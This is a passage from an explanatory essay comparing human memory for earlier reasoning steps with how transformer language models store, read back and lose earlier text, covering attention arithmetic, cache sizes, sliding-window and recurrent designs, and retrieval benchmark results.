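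Psychologists still disagree about how experts do this. According to a rival account, template theory, they fill in slots in patterns they already know. The claim that interruptions do little harm is also in doubt outside chess. In early studies, interrupted readers slowed down but understood the text as well as before. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) point out in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension* that a person can recognize or recall information from a text without being able to connect it with information elsewhere in the text. When they tested whether readers could make these connections, interruptions did impair comprehension. Delaney adds that this research involved longer and more demanding interruptions, and that the harm is clearest for people with low working memory capacity. Step 40 of a proof mostly involves connecting results from different places, so the later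 experiments are probably the better guide.

### Forgetting one's own reasons

People may remember a conclusion without remembering what led them to it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues studied this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice.

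Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 percent of the 354 trials in which the face they had chosen was replaced with another. Including what they said in interviews afterwards raised this to at most 26 percent. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some people cited features that only the new face had, so they must have made up the reason on the spot. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, which suggests that they still remembered something about it. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

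Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey with 12 statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them but left the ratings unchanged. When asked to explain their ratings, 69 percent of people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed about a third of the reversals on statements they had rated at the extreme ends of the scale.

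Some of these people may have noticed and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran computer versions of the photograph experiment and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They mentioned 56 percent of the swaps at the time and later identified 83 percent of the rest. Pupils widen with surprise, and theirs widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when they said nothing. Nine of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

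A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, gave a less clear result. Participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned, though their pupils again widened. So reluctance to speak up probably explains some of the original result, and the difficulty of remembering strangers' faces may explain more of it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also found a large gap, with its 87 adolescents detecting about 10 percent of changes at the time and more than half afterwards.

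People who prefer one face to another may never have had reasons they could remember. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) instead tested people on their own written arguments, which are much closer to proofs. Participants solved five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise, and wrote an argument for each answer. Immediately afterwards, they saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and someone else's answer and argument, and could change their answers. For one problem, the researchers switched the labels. They told the participant that she had given a different answer, and presented her real answer and argument as another person's.

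| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who had not noticed | 56% | 58% |
| The same, if their original answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| The same, if their original answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

About half the participants therefore failed to recognize an argument they had written a few minutes earlier, even with the text in front of them. Some of the others may have failed too, since only about a third of those who said they had noticed could say which problem it was. People do not seem to have hidden what they noticed for fear of losing their payment. In the second experiment, telling half of the participants that they would be paid whatever they answered made almost no difference.

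People who missed the switch made a memory error by accepting someone else's answer as their own. Rejecting their own argument wasn't a memory error, and it mostly helped, because people rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones. Among those who missed the switch in the first experiment, the share with a valid answer to that problem rose from 41 to 62 percent. People whose original answer was valid were less likely to miss the switch, perhaps because they remembered their reasoning better. They may also have thought about the problem again and seen that the answer presented as theirs was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

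### Paper and re-derivation

Mathematicians don't usually test their memory this way. They write down intermediate results, number their equations and state lemmas separately so they can find them again. When they look back at step 3, they have its exact wording, whether or not this counts as remembering it. Leonhard Euler remained very productive after he went blind, but he dictated to assistants, who kept the written record.

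People also re-derive what they can't recall. A mathematician who can't remember whether a formula has a plus or a minus sign will often work it out again, or try it on a simple case, instead of looking it up. Henri Poincaré wrote in a 1908 essay on mathematical discovery that his memory was too poor to make him a good chess player, but that it didn't fail him in difficult proofs because he had a sense of the whole argument and could see where each step belonged. When he repeated a proof he had learned, he felt that he could have invented it. This is one man's account of his own mind, but it fits the finding that people remember a story better when explanatory links connect its parts.

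Neither habit guarantees that the step was right. Notes preserve mistakes too, and people are lenient with arguments they know are their own. In Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, participants first gave quick, intuitive answers and then had to justify them. On the problem that the researchers later switched, 67 of the 86 people who did not notice the switch had kept their quick answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a valid answer as an invalid one. Re-deriving a step is a better check than rereading it only if the person works through it again.

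### What a person rebuilds during one argument

If the prover works without notes, she probably rebuilds the wording of her earlier steps almost every time she returns to them, since wording she hasn't deliberately memorized is mostly gone within a minute. She often rebuilds her reasons too. If someone asks her at step 40 why n is even, she is likely to give a justification that makes sense to her now, which may not be the one she used at step 3.

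She may still remember the result itself. "n is even" is short and meaningful, and if she knew she would need it, she had good reason to store it well. Sachs's listeners remembered the meaning of sentences after forgetting their form, and chess players remember whole positions through interruptions. But she would remember the result as gist, so she could easily forget a condition such as "provided that n is greater than 2".

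This conclusion is inferred from similar cases, because none of these experiments followed people through a long proof of their own and tested how well they remembered its earlier steps. A direct test would record mathematicians reasoning aloud without notes, stop them at intervals to ask for an earlier result and the reason for it, and compare their answers with the recording. Even then, a correct answer would not show whether the mathematician had remembered the step or quickly derived it again, and she might not know either.

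## What a transformer stores and how it reads it back

Anyone who has a language model's weights can print every number the model has stored about step 3 and follow the arithmetic that carries that information to step 40, whereas nobody can look inside a mathematician's head to see what is left of step 3. In a standard transformer, the record is exact, but the model reads it as a blend of many tokens, and parts of it become readable only late in the computation.

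### How one token reads another

Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, and every layer adds to that vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only way information can pass between tokens inside the layers.

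At each layer, the model multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices to produce a key, a value and a query. It stores the key and value in the cache and uses the query immediately, comparing it with the key of every token so far and taking most from the values whose keys match best. Each layer runs several of these searches in parallel, called heads, each with different matrices.

A value can hold much more than the token it belongs to, because earlier layers have already processed it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a model that reads "Michael Jordan plays" and predicts "basketball". Attention brings information about "Michael" into the position of "Jordan". The multilayer perceptrons combine the two names into one person and add facts about him from the weights, including that he plays basketball. When the model processes "plays", a head in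 a later layer reads that fact from the position of "Jordan", although "basketball" appears nowhere in the text. The stored values for "even" in step 3 could likewise include facts the proof doesn't state, such as that n squared is even.

### The attention formula

For one head, the current token reads

softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

where

- q is the current token's query, a row of d numbers;
- d is the length of each query and key, which is 128 in Llama 3 70B;
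- K is a table of keys, with one row for each token up to and including the current one;
- ᵀ means swapping the table's rows and columns, so that qKᵀ is a list with one score per token;
- V is the table of values, with its rows in the same order.

A score is high when the query and the key have large numbers of the same sign in the same places. Dividing by √d, about 11.3 here, stops scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. Softmax then raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted average of the values.

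Suppose an attention head at step 40 has to retrieve whether n is even, and the context contains only three tokens: "even" from step 3, "odd" from an assumption the model tried at step 17 and dropped, and an irrelevant "the".

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "even" (step 3) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.87 |
| "odd" (step 17) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| "the" | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

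The head returns a blend of all three values, mostly from step 3. If one entry in each value is 1 for even, −1 for odd and 0 for neither, the head returns about 0.75 for that entry, a number that none of the three tokens stored.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so attention always blends tokens to some extent. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes a transformer designed to gather all the tokens in a window at a single position, and even this transformer recovers a token's content with some error. The error may be harmless, because a later layer could treat any value well above 0 as "even", and then 0.75 would work as well as 1.

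### Dilution in long contexts

Real contexts contain thousands of tokens, and each one gets a share of the attention weight. If the target token scores 4 and n other tokens score 0, the target adds e^4 (about 54.6) to the total and each of the others adds 1, so the target's weight is about 54.6/(54.6 + n).

| Rivals (n) | Target's weight if it scores 4 | Score the target needs for a weight of one half |
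|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 13.8 |

With 10,000 irrelevant tokens in the context, about 99.5 percent of the attention weight goes to them, so the result is nearly useless for retrieving the target, even though the target's key and value are still stored exactly.

The last column shows how a model can avoid this. The target gets half of the weight when its score equals the natural logarithm of n, which grows slowly. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the rule that the gap between the target's score and the rest has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the largest weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *DashAttention* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is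 spread. In long contexts, the entropy of softmax attention grows in line with log n, the entropy of a perfectly even spread.

We can't tell from the formula how badly this spreading of attention affects a trained model. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 heads, and one with a sharp enough match might be enough for step 40. But the problem does occur in practice. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested retrieval from contexts of up to about a million tokens and attributes the failures it found to this spreading.

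One proposed remedy is to multiply every score by s log n, where n is the number of tokens in the context and s is a constant that developers tune. If the target's score originally led each rival's by g, this changes the ratio of its weight to each rival's from e^g to n^(sg). The target's weight then approaches 1 as the context grows, provided sg is greater than 1. Another remedy is to choose a shortlist of documents first and apply softmax only to those. Some designs replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

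All of these sharpen the search, which helps only if the right token has the highest score. A proof may contain a dozen similar inequalities with similar keys. If two of them score 4, they get equal weight no matter how few other tokens there are. If the wrong one scores slightly higher, sharpening gives it even more weight.

### The size of the record

The 64 heads in each layer of Llama 3 70B share keys and values in groups of eight, so the cache needs only eight keys and eight values per token and layer. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, describe this arrangement, grouped-query attention, as the usual one in leading models of that kind. For each token, the cache therefore holds

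2 × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions = 163,840 numbers,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. At two bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, who reach the same figure, estimate that the text itself takes about 4.5 bytes per token. The cache for a forty-step argument of 1,000 tokens would take up 328 megabytes, over 70,000 times as much as the argument.

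The model calculated all of these numbers from the text and the weights, so it doesn't have 70,000 times as much information about the argument. The cache contains nothing about the argument that the text and the weights don't already determine, but it stores the results of calculations the model has already done. For example, "Michael Jordan" and a set of weights determine that the next word is probably "basketball", but the model still has to calculate that.

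### Earlier states stay fixed

When a transformer processes a token, it can use only that token and the ones before it. The model enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

New text never changes the stored states of earlier text. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves this one layer at a time. Suppose a model has processed 100 tokens and now adds another. The vectors entering the first layer for the first 100 depend only on those tokens and their positions, so they stay the same. Attention gives token 101 no weight when it updates these vectors, and the multilayer perceptron processes each token separately, so the vectors leaving the first layer also stay the same. The same argument applies to every later layer.

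Later thoughts seem able to change what a person remembers. In Bartlett's experiments, an explanation that someone offered only as a comment could later turn up as part of the story. What a transformer writes at step 30 cannot alter its record of step 3 in this way.

But the model can't correct its stored states either. When it drops the assumption from step 17 that n is odd, only the states from that point on reflect the change. Similarly, if a problem uses a symbol before defining it, the states for the first use contain no information from the definition. A person can reread the earlier sentence with the definition in mind, but a standard transformer can do this only if the sentence appears again in its context after the definition.

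### The same text gives the same states

If a system deletes the cache and runs the same model over the same text, it gets the same keys and values back. Choosing tokens involves chance, but computing keys and values from tokens already in the text does not. Processing existing text this way is called prefill, and it can handle all the tokens in parallel because it doesn't have to wait for the model to choose them.

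Kfir and Kfir require the same rules about which tokens can read which and the same form of storage, as well as the same complete text, weights and positions. Under these conditions the two caches are mathematically identical. On real hardware they can differ slightly, because computers round the results of additions, and adding the same numbers in a different order may change the rounding. Beckmann and Butlin think these differences are probably too small to change what the states represent.

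When a conversation moves from one server to another, Beckmann and Butlin report, systems usually send the text and recompute the cache, because the cache itself is so large. So language models, like people, rebuild their records of the past. The difference is that a model starts from the complete text and gets essentially the same result every time, whereas a person has only partial traces of the original.

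### Later layers only

A layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it. Only the layers above it can therefore read its output, and the top layer's output never enters the cache (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*). In an 80-layer model, for example, layer 60's output at step 3 first enters the cache at layer 61. At step 40, the model can't read that output until it reaches layer 61, which leaves 20 layers to use it.

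If step 40 needs the result at a lower layer, for example at layer 30 to decide which case to consider, the model has to recompute it or do without it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as naming the mother of a song's singer. Models sometimes identified the singer at so high a layer that too few layers remained to find the mother. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of these failures.

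Writing the result down solves the problem. If the model outputs the token "even", that token becomes the next input to the first layer, and all 80 layers can use it. This explains much of the value of a chain of thought. The number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence in one forward pass, but each token it writes lets it start again from the first layer with an earlier result as input.

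The written token can carry very little information, however. Tirosh and colleagues point out that choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. By comparison, the vector that leaves the top layer of Llama 3 70B contains 8,192 numbers.

### What choosing a token discards

The system usually picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes from that vector. Suppose the model gives "even" a probability of 0.55 and "odd" 0.45, and the system picks "even". The next pass receives the same token as it would have if the probability had been 0.99, so its input includes neither the alternative nor how close the two probabilities were.

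The cache may keep some sign of the close decision, since it holds the states that led up to it. But the states that best reflect the decision are likely to be near the top, where few layers can read them. Rerunning the model on the text up to that point would recover the probabilities almost exactly, but the model can't look them up later. Even when a system recomputes the whole cache, it uses only the output at the last position to choose a token. By contrast, a person who wrote "n is even" after much hesitation may well remember that she hesitated.

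Researchers have built transformers without this restriction. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer vector back into the model along with the chosen token, and Tirosh and colleagues feed back the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens. Tirosh and colleagues tested their method on a task in which the model is given a starting order of five objects and a series of rearrangements, and must produce the final order. A standard two-layer transformer solved series of up to 6 rearrangements but did no better than chance on series of 12 or more. A two-layer model with feedback solved series of every length up to 16, the longest in its training. So far, both groups have tested only language models with up to a billion weights, which is small by current standards.

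### Designs that keep less

Keeping a full record takes a lot of computing resources. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that the maximum throughput of Llama 8B on one processor fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Many recent models therefore store less, and they differ in how they reduce the record.

The mildest method makes each entry smaller. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token and layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. Kfir and Kfir calculate that a model with DeepSeek-V3's design needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Llama 3 70B. Each token still has its own entry, which stays fixed. Because the model is trained to use these compressed vectors, nothing is lost between storing and reading them. By contrast, compressing the cache of an already trained model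 can change its answers.

A layer with a sliding window reads only the most recent W tokens, and the system deletes older entries from that layer's cache. Information can still travel further than W tokens, because a token's representation can carry information from earlier tokens, and a later token can read that representation at the next layer. Each layer extends the reach by W − 1 tokens, so L layers can extend it by L(W − 1), or 16,352 tokens with a 512-token window and 32 layers.

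DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models pass information along like this. They imposed a 512-token window on five models and gave each a secret code followed by filler. Just after the code's own entry had left the cache, each model had to choose the code from four candidates. Muse Glimmer, a recent model from Meta, was right every time, Mistral 7B 97 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 82 percent. Two small Qwen models scored 47 and 32 percent, where guessing would give 25. When the researchers instead recomputed the cache from the last 512 tokens of text, which no longer included the code, the models could only guess. Muse Glimmer and Mistral 7B are both designed with sliding windows, so they may have learned in training to pass information along.

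In this setting, recomputing from the remaining text gives different states, because the cache holds information that is no longer in the text. By then the code had no entry of its own and survived only through its effects on the states of later tokens, which is closer to a human memory trace than to a stored copy.

Recurrent layers keep a state of fixed size and update it with every token, instead of storing separate entries. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, explain that an entry in a key-value cache identifies a token's position, while an entry in a recurrent state combines contributions from many tokens. In the simplest version, the new state is a fixed fraction of the old one plus a contribution from the current token. With a fraction of 0.99, only about 0.01 percent of step 3's contribution remains after 900 tokens. Real models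 learn when to keep information and when to let it decay or overwrite it, so they can preserve an important result for much longer, but later text still changes the record of earlier text. Running the model again over the complete text would produce the same state, with the same losses.

| Type of layer | What it keeps | Does every token have its own entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Keys and values for every token | Yes |
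| Latent attention | A compressed vector for every token | Yes |
| Sliding window | Keys and values for the last W tokens | Only recent tokens |
| Recurrent | A state of fixed size | No |

Recent open models often combine these types. Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one with full attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model from 12 November 2026 with 40 sliding-window layers and 8 that read the whole context. According to Fu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super mix recurrent layers with attention. So does Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to its announcement, it has 2.8 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a larger version of the earlier Kimi Linear. One Kimi Linear model has 20 recurrent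 layers and 7 with latent attention.

In most of these models, some layers still keep an entry for every token, so the record of step 3 remains in the cache, but fewer layers can read it directly than in Llama 3 70B. The leading closed models may use similar designs, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' architectures.

### What is available and what the model uses

Analysis of the architecture shows only what a later token could read. DeLise and Cromelin's formula for the reach of sliding windows gives the greatest distance over which one token could affect another, but they note that it doesn't guarantee that anything useful travels that far. *All for One* (2025) similarly notes that attention could combine information from all the tokens starting in the first layer, but the early layers may mostly process simple features of each token. To test this, the researchers replaced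 tokens' early states with averages that carry no information about the other tokens in the problem, and checked whether the model could still do mental arithmetic.

Examining a trained model's cache reveals somewhat more, but has the same limitation. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) used changes in a model's cached vectors over the course of an answer to calculate a score that could help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 75 percent of the time on a set of theorem-based questions and 64 percent of the time on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The cache therefore contains some indication of whether the answer is right, but the model may not use it.

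Likewise, if the model writes "since n is even" at step 40 of the proof, it may have read this from step 3 or derived it again from the problem, which is also in its context. Both routes could produce the same words. Large attention weights on step 3 would not show which route the model took, since later layers may not use what a head has read. A better test would be to change "even" to "odd" in step 3, recompute the cache and see whether step 40 also changes.

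## Tests of how accurately language models retrieve earlier text

Language models learn exact retrieval in training. A transformer with random weights stores a key and a value for every token, as a trained one does, but it can't use them to find anything. Researchers measure exact retrieval by giving a model some text and testing what it can reproduce or pick out. Trained models are much better than people at repeating what they have read, but they can fail badly when a text contains many similar items and only one is right.

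### Repeated lists and passages

The early experiments used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is small by current standards. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) gave it short stories in which a woman writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. They measured how unexpected each noun was by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that noun. A noun with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

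| Second list (ten nouns) | GPT-2: surprisal relative to the first list | Same design, much less training text |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

When a list of nouns was repeated, GPT-2 expected the same nouns in their original order. If a noun's surprisal falls from 10 bits on the first list to 2 percent of that on the second, its probability rises from about 0.1 percent to 87 percent. Increasing the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens made little difference. Scrambling the matrices that produce keys and queries raised surprisal on repeated lists of related nouns from 3 percent to 90 percent of its first-list value, so this retrieval depends on attention.

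They also tested an LSTM, an older recurrent design. When predicting the second list, it gave only slightly higher probability to nouns of the same kind as those in the first, and its predictions showed no sign of reflecting their order. Like Sachs's listeners, it retained some of the gist but not the wording.

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, studied when language models develop the ability to retrieve earlier text verbatim. They tested models with 14 million to 12 billion weights at 18 points in training. In all of them, the ability appeared suddenly, after about 1 percent of the training text. Around that point, the models retrieved concrete nouns better than abstract ones, as people do in some memory tasks. By the end of training, only the two smallest models still showed this difference.

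Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared GPT-2 with 100 people at predicting the next word. Participants saw passages from spoken stories one word at a time, each passage two to four times in a row, and regularly had to guess the next word with only the last ten words on the screen. For one passage, the correlation between how well people and GPT-2 predicted each word fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after one presentation.

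The researchers traced this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and read the token that followed it. When they adjusted the heads in one layer to favour recent tokens, the model's guesses became more like people's, even on passages they had not used to make the adjustment. An induction head can copy a proof the same way it copies a shopping list, so near-perfect repetition isn't evidence that a model understands what it repeats.

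### Models with a deliberately limited memory

Researchers who want models to stand in for human readers or students are now trying to make them forget. Wang and colleagues made models' scores more human-like by limiting the models to four short notes. Reminding the models that human memory is limited had little consistent effect. Showing GPT-5.4 the answers of five people also made its scores more human-like, but only when those answers came from the same task.

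Models and people made different mistakes even when their scores matched. In the digit task, when models with a reminder about human memory limits made mistakes, they usually got one or two digits in the middle wrong. Of their wrong answers, 87 percent had the right length, compared with 55 percent of people's. Models with four notes often left off the end of the sequence. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for models with the reminder and 94 percent for models with the notes.

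Wang and colleagues then used the models to predict which of two short biographies people would remember better. The best model, working from four notes, chose correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models forget when most of their record is removed, but apparently not in the way people do.

### The position of the answer and the wording of the question

A model can also fail to use text that is intact in its context. In a 2023 study, Nelson Liu and colleagues put a passage containing the answer to a question among other passages, and found that models used it best when it was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse than with no passages at all.

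This resembles the human tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best. But Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found no such effect when they tested GPT-4.1's recognition of words from 12-word lists, because it recognized every word. People show the effect when recalling lists of that length, whereas in models it seems to arise with long inputs.

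Many retrieval tests are also easy because the question repeats words from the passage that answers it. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes this overlap. For example, a character in the text might live next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7 percent in texts of 32,000 tokens. Proofs often require this kind of retrieval. For example, step 40 may depend on whether n/2 is a whole number, while the relevant earlier line states that n is even.

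### Interference from similar items

Models retrieve values less accurately when a text repeatedly changes the value of the same thing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", then asked for the latest value in each of 46 categories. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy declined roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number, and most of the errors were earlier values from the right category. Accuracy also declined when the researchers kept the length of the text constant, so similar items reduce accuracy independently of length.

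Telling the models to ignore the old values barely helped. Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier research, which found that people can follow such instructions and that their recall typically stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent to 3 percent. Accuracy on the first value was still 96 percent at 50 values, but fell to 73 percent at 100 and 25 percent at 300. Across all difficulty levels, every model did better on first values than on latest values. In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts old information more than old information disrupts new.

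When the models were wrong, they gave either no value or, about as often, another value from the same category. Values that appeared nowhere in the text made up less than 1 percent of errors. Bartlett's readers, by contrast, added things that were not in the story.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. OpenAI's o1, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, tied for the best score on first values but ranked 35th on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both. The hardest condition contains 13,800 pairs, which is too many to fit in the study's smallest context windows of about 8,000 tokens. Some failures in that condition may therefore have happened because models could not read some of the text, although context length did not predict how well models remembered first values.

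A long search for a proof may reuse the letter k for a new quantity in case after case, though a proof doesn't give any variable 300 values in succession. If a model uses an old value of k, its mistake will look reasonable in that step.

Cao and colleagues found a related problem with combinations. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of invented objects and their locations, with 1 to 20 locations per object, and then asked about pairs that were on the list and pairs that recombined its items. The model recognized at least 97 percent of the real pairs however many locations each object had. But it wrongly accepted 17 percent of the recombined pairs when each object had one location and 53 percent when each had twenty. False acceptance also rises in people, from 9 percent with one association to 22 percent with four in a 1983 experiment that the researchers cite. The equivalent error in a proof would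 be remembering every inequality and condition but attaching a condition to the wrong inequality.

Interference sometimes affects models less than people. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out which animal ate the malt. Oh and Linzen report that transformers have much less trouble with such sentences, and suggest this may be because they can run many searches of the earlier text at once.

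### Recent scores on very long texts

In MRCR, a common benchmark, a model must retrieve a particular piece of writing from a long conversation that contains several similar ones. In an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model has to return the second poem about tapirs. The hardest version contains eight similar items, so it tests interference as well as length.

Scores on this version rose quickly during 2026, though not with every release. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. CodingFleet, a software company's blog, gives scores for three later models, and in September the programmer Simon Willison reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

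| Model | Context length in tokens | Score with eight similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256,000 to 512,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Picking one of eight similar items out of a text longer than most books is nearly a solved problem for the best models. This doesn't mean they could handle 300 similar items.

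Another benchmark, GraphWalks, requires a model to combine what it retrieves. The context lists the links in a large network. In one version, the model has to find every point that links directly to a given point, and in another it has to follow links outwards for several steps. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct version at a million tokens. On the multi-step version, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Since the model finds direct links almost perfectly at a million tokens, most of the difficulty must come from using one result to look up the next, as a proof uses its earlier steps to reach later ones.

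The forty-step proof is only about 1,000 tokens long, so the problems with very long texts shouldn't affect it. They matter more for chains of thought that run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and include false starts and abandoned cases.

### False memories of word lists

Several groups have given models the lists of related words that lead people to falsely remember another related word, such as "window", that was not listed. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, showed six open models 12 of these lists and then asked, one at a time, whether each of 168 words had appeared in them. The larger models correctly rejected the unlisted related words at least 98.9 percent of the time. In the human study that supplied the lists, people rejected those words 30 percent of the time.

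Smaller models made more errors. Gemma 2 9B wrongly accepted 20 percent of the missing related words and none of the unrelated ones, a weaker form of the human pattern. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of both kinds, so it was probably just bad at the task.

Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as susceptible to false memories of this kind, though the effect they measured was small. The model recognized every word on the lists, but it also accepted 11.4 percent of the missing related words and 5.3 percent of other words that were not on the lists. Two smaller open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected all the missing related words. As in the digit task, the models could still read the lists when they answered.

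*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes a much simpler system that made errors about as often as people do. The system stores each word as a vector, placed so that words with similar meanings are close together, and accepts a word as familiar if its vector is close enough to a stored one. With the cutoff set so that it accepted no unrelated words, it accepted 58 percent of the related words that had not been stored, compared with about 55 percent for people.

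| | Missing related words accepted |
|---|---|
| People, in the study de Langis and colleagues use | 70% |
| Store searched by similarity of meaning | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11% |
| Larger open models in de Langis and colleagues' study | 0 to 1% |

How closely the system matches people depends partly on the cutoff, but it accepted more related words than unrelated ones across a wide range of cutoffs. A store searched only by meaning makes this error because "window" is close in meaning to "glass", "pane" and "sill". A language model can also check for the word itself, which seems to prevent most of the errors. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, the similarity search uses only gist, while the language model also has a verbatim trace that doesn't fade.

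### Retelling stories

Stories can change a great deal when models pass them along a chain, as stories did in Bartlett's experiments. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes 50-step chains with six models. At each step, a model receives only the previous version and an instruction, such as to rephrase it. In a 50-step story chain from *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), stretches of exact copying alternated with stretches of change. The word "magic" stayed in the story for almost all of the steps, while "learn" disappeared after a few.

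Translation has a similar effect. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion grows as a text is repeatedly translated back and forth between languages, especially when the chain involves more languages or models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) extends the chains to 100 steps and tests the results on human readers, who may not notice the changes and may even prefer the altered text.

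These changes resemble reconstruction, but they have a different source from those in Bartlett's experiments. His participants no longer had the story in front of them, whereas the model can read the whole previous version at every step of these chains. It changes the text because it is rewriting or translating it, and the next step cannot undo the change because the earlier version is gone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tests whether such results depend on the instructions, using 15-step chains under three sets of instructions, including one that does not mention accuracy. Bartlett's experiments raised the same problem, since he did not stress accuracy either.

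A chain of thought normally keeps its original steps, so these retelling chains are closer to what happens in systems that summarize earlier reasoning and discard the original.

### Recalling from weights
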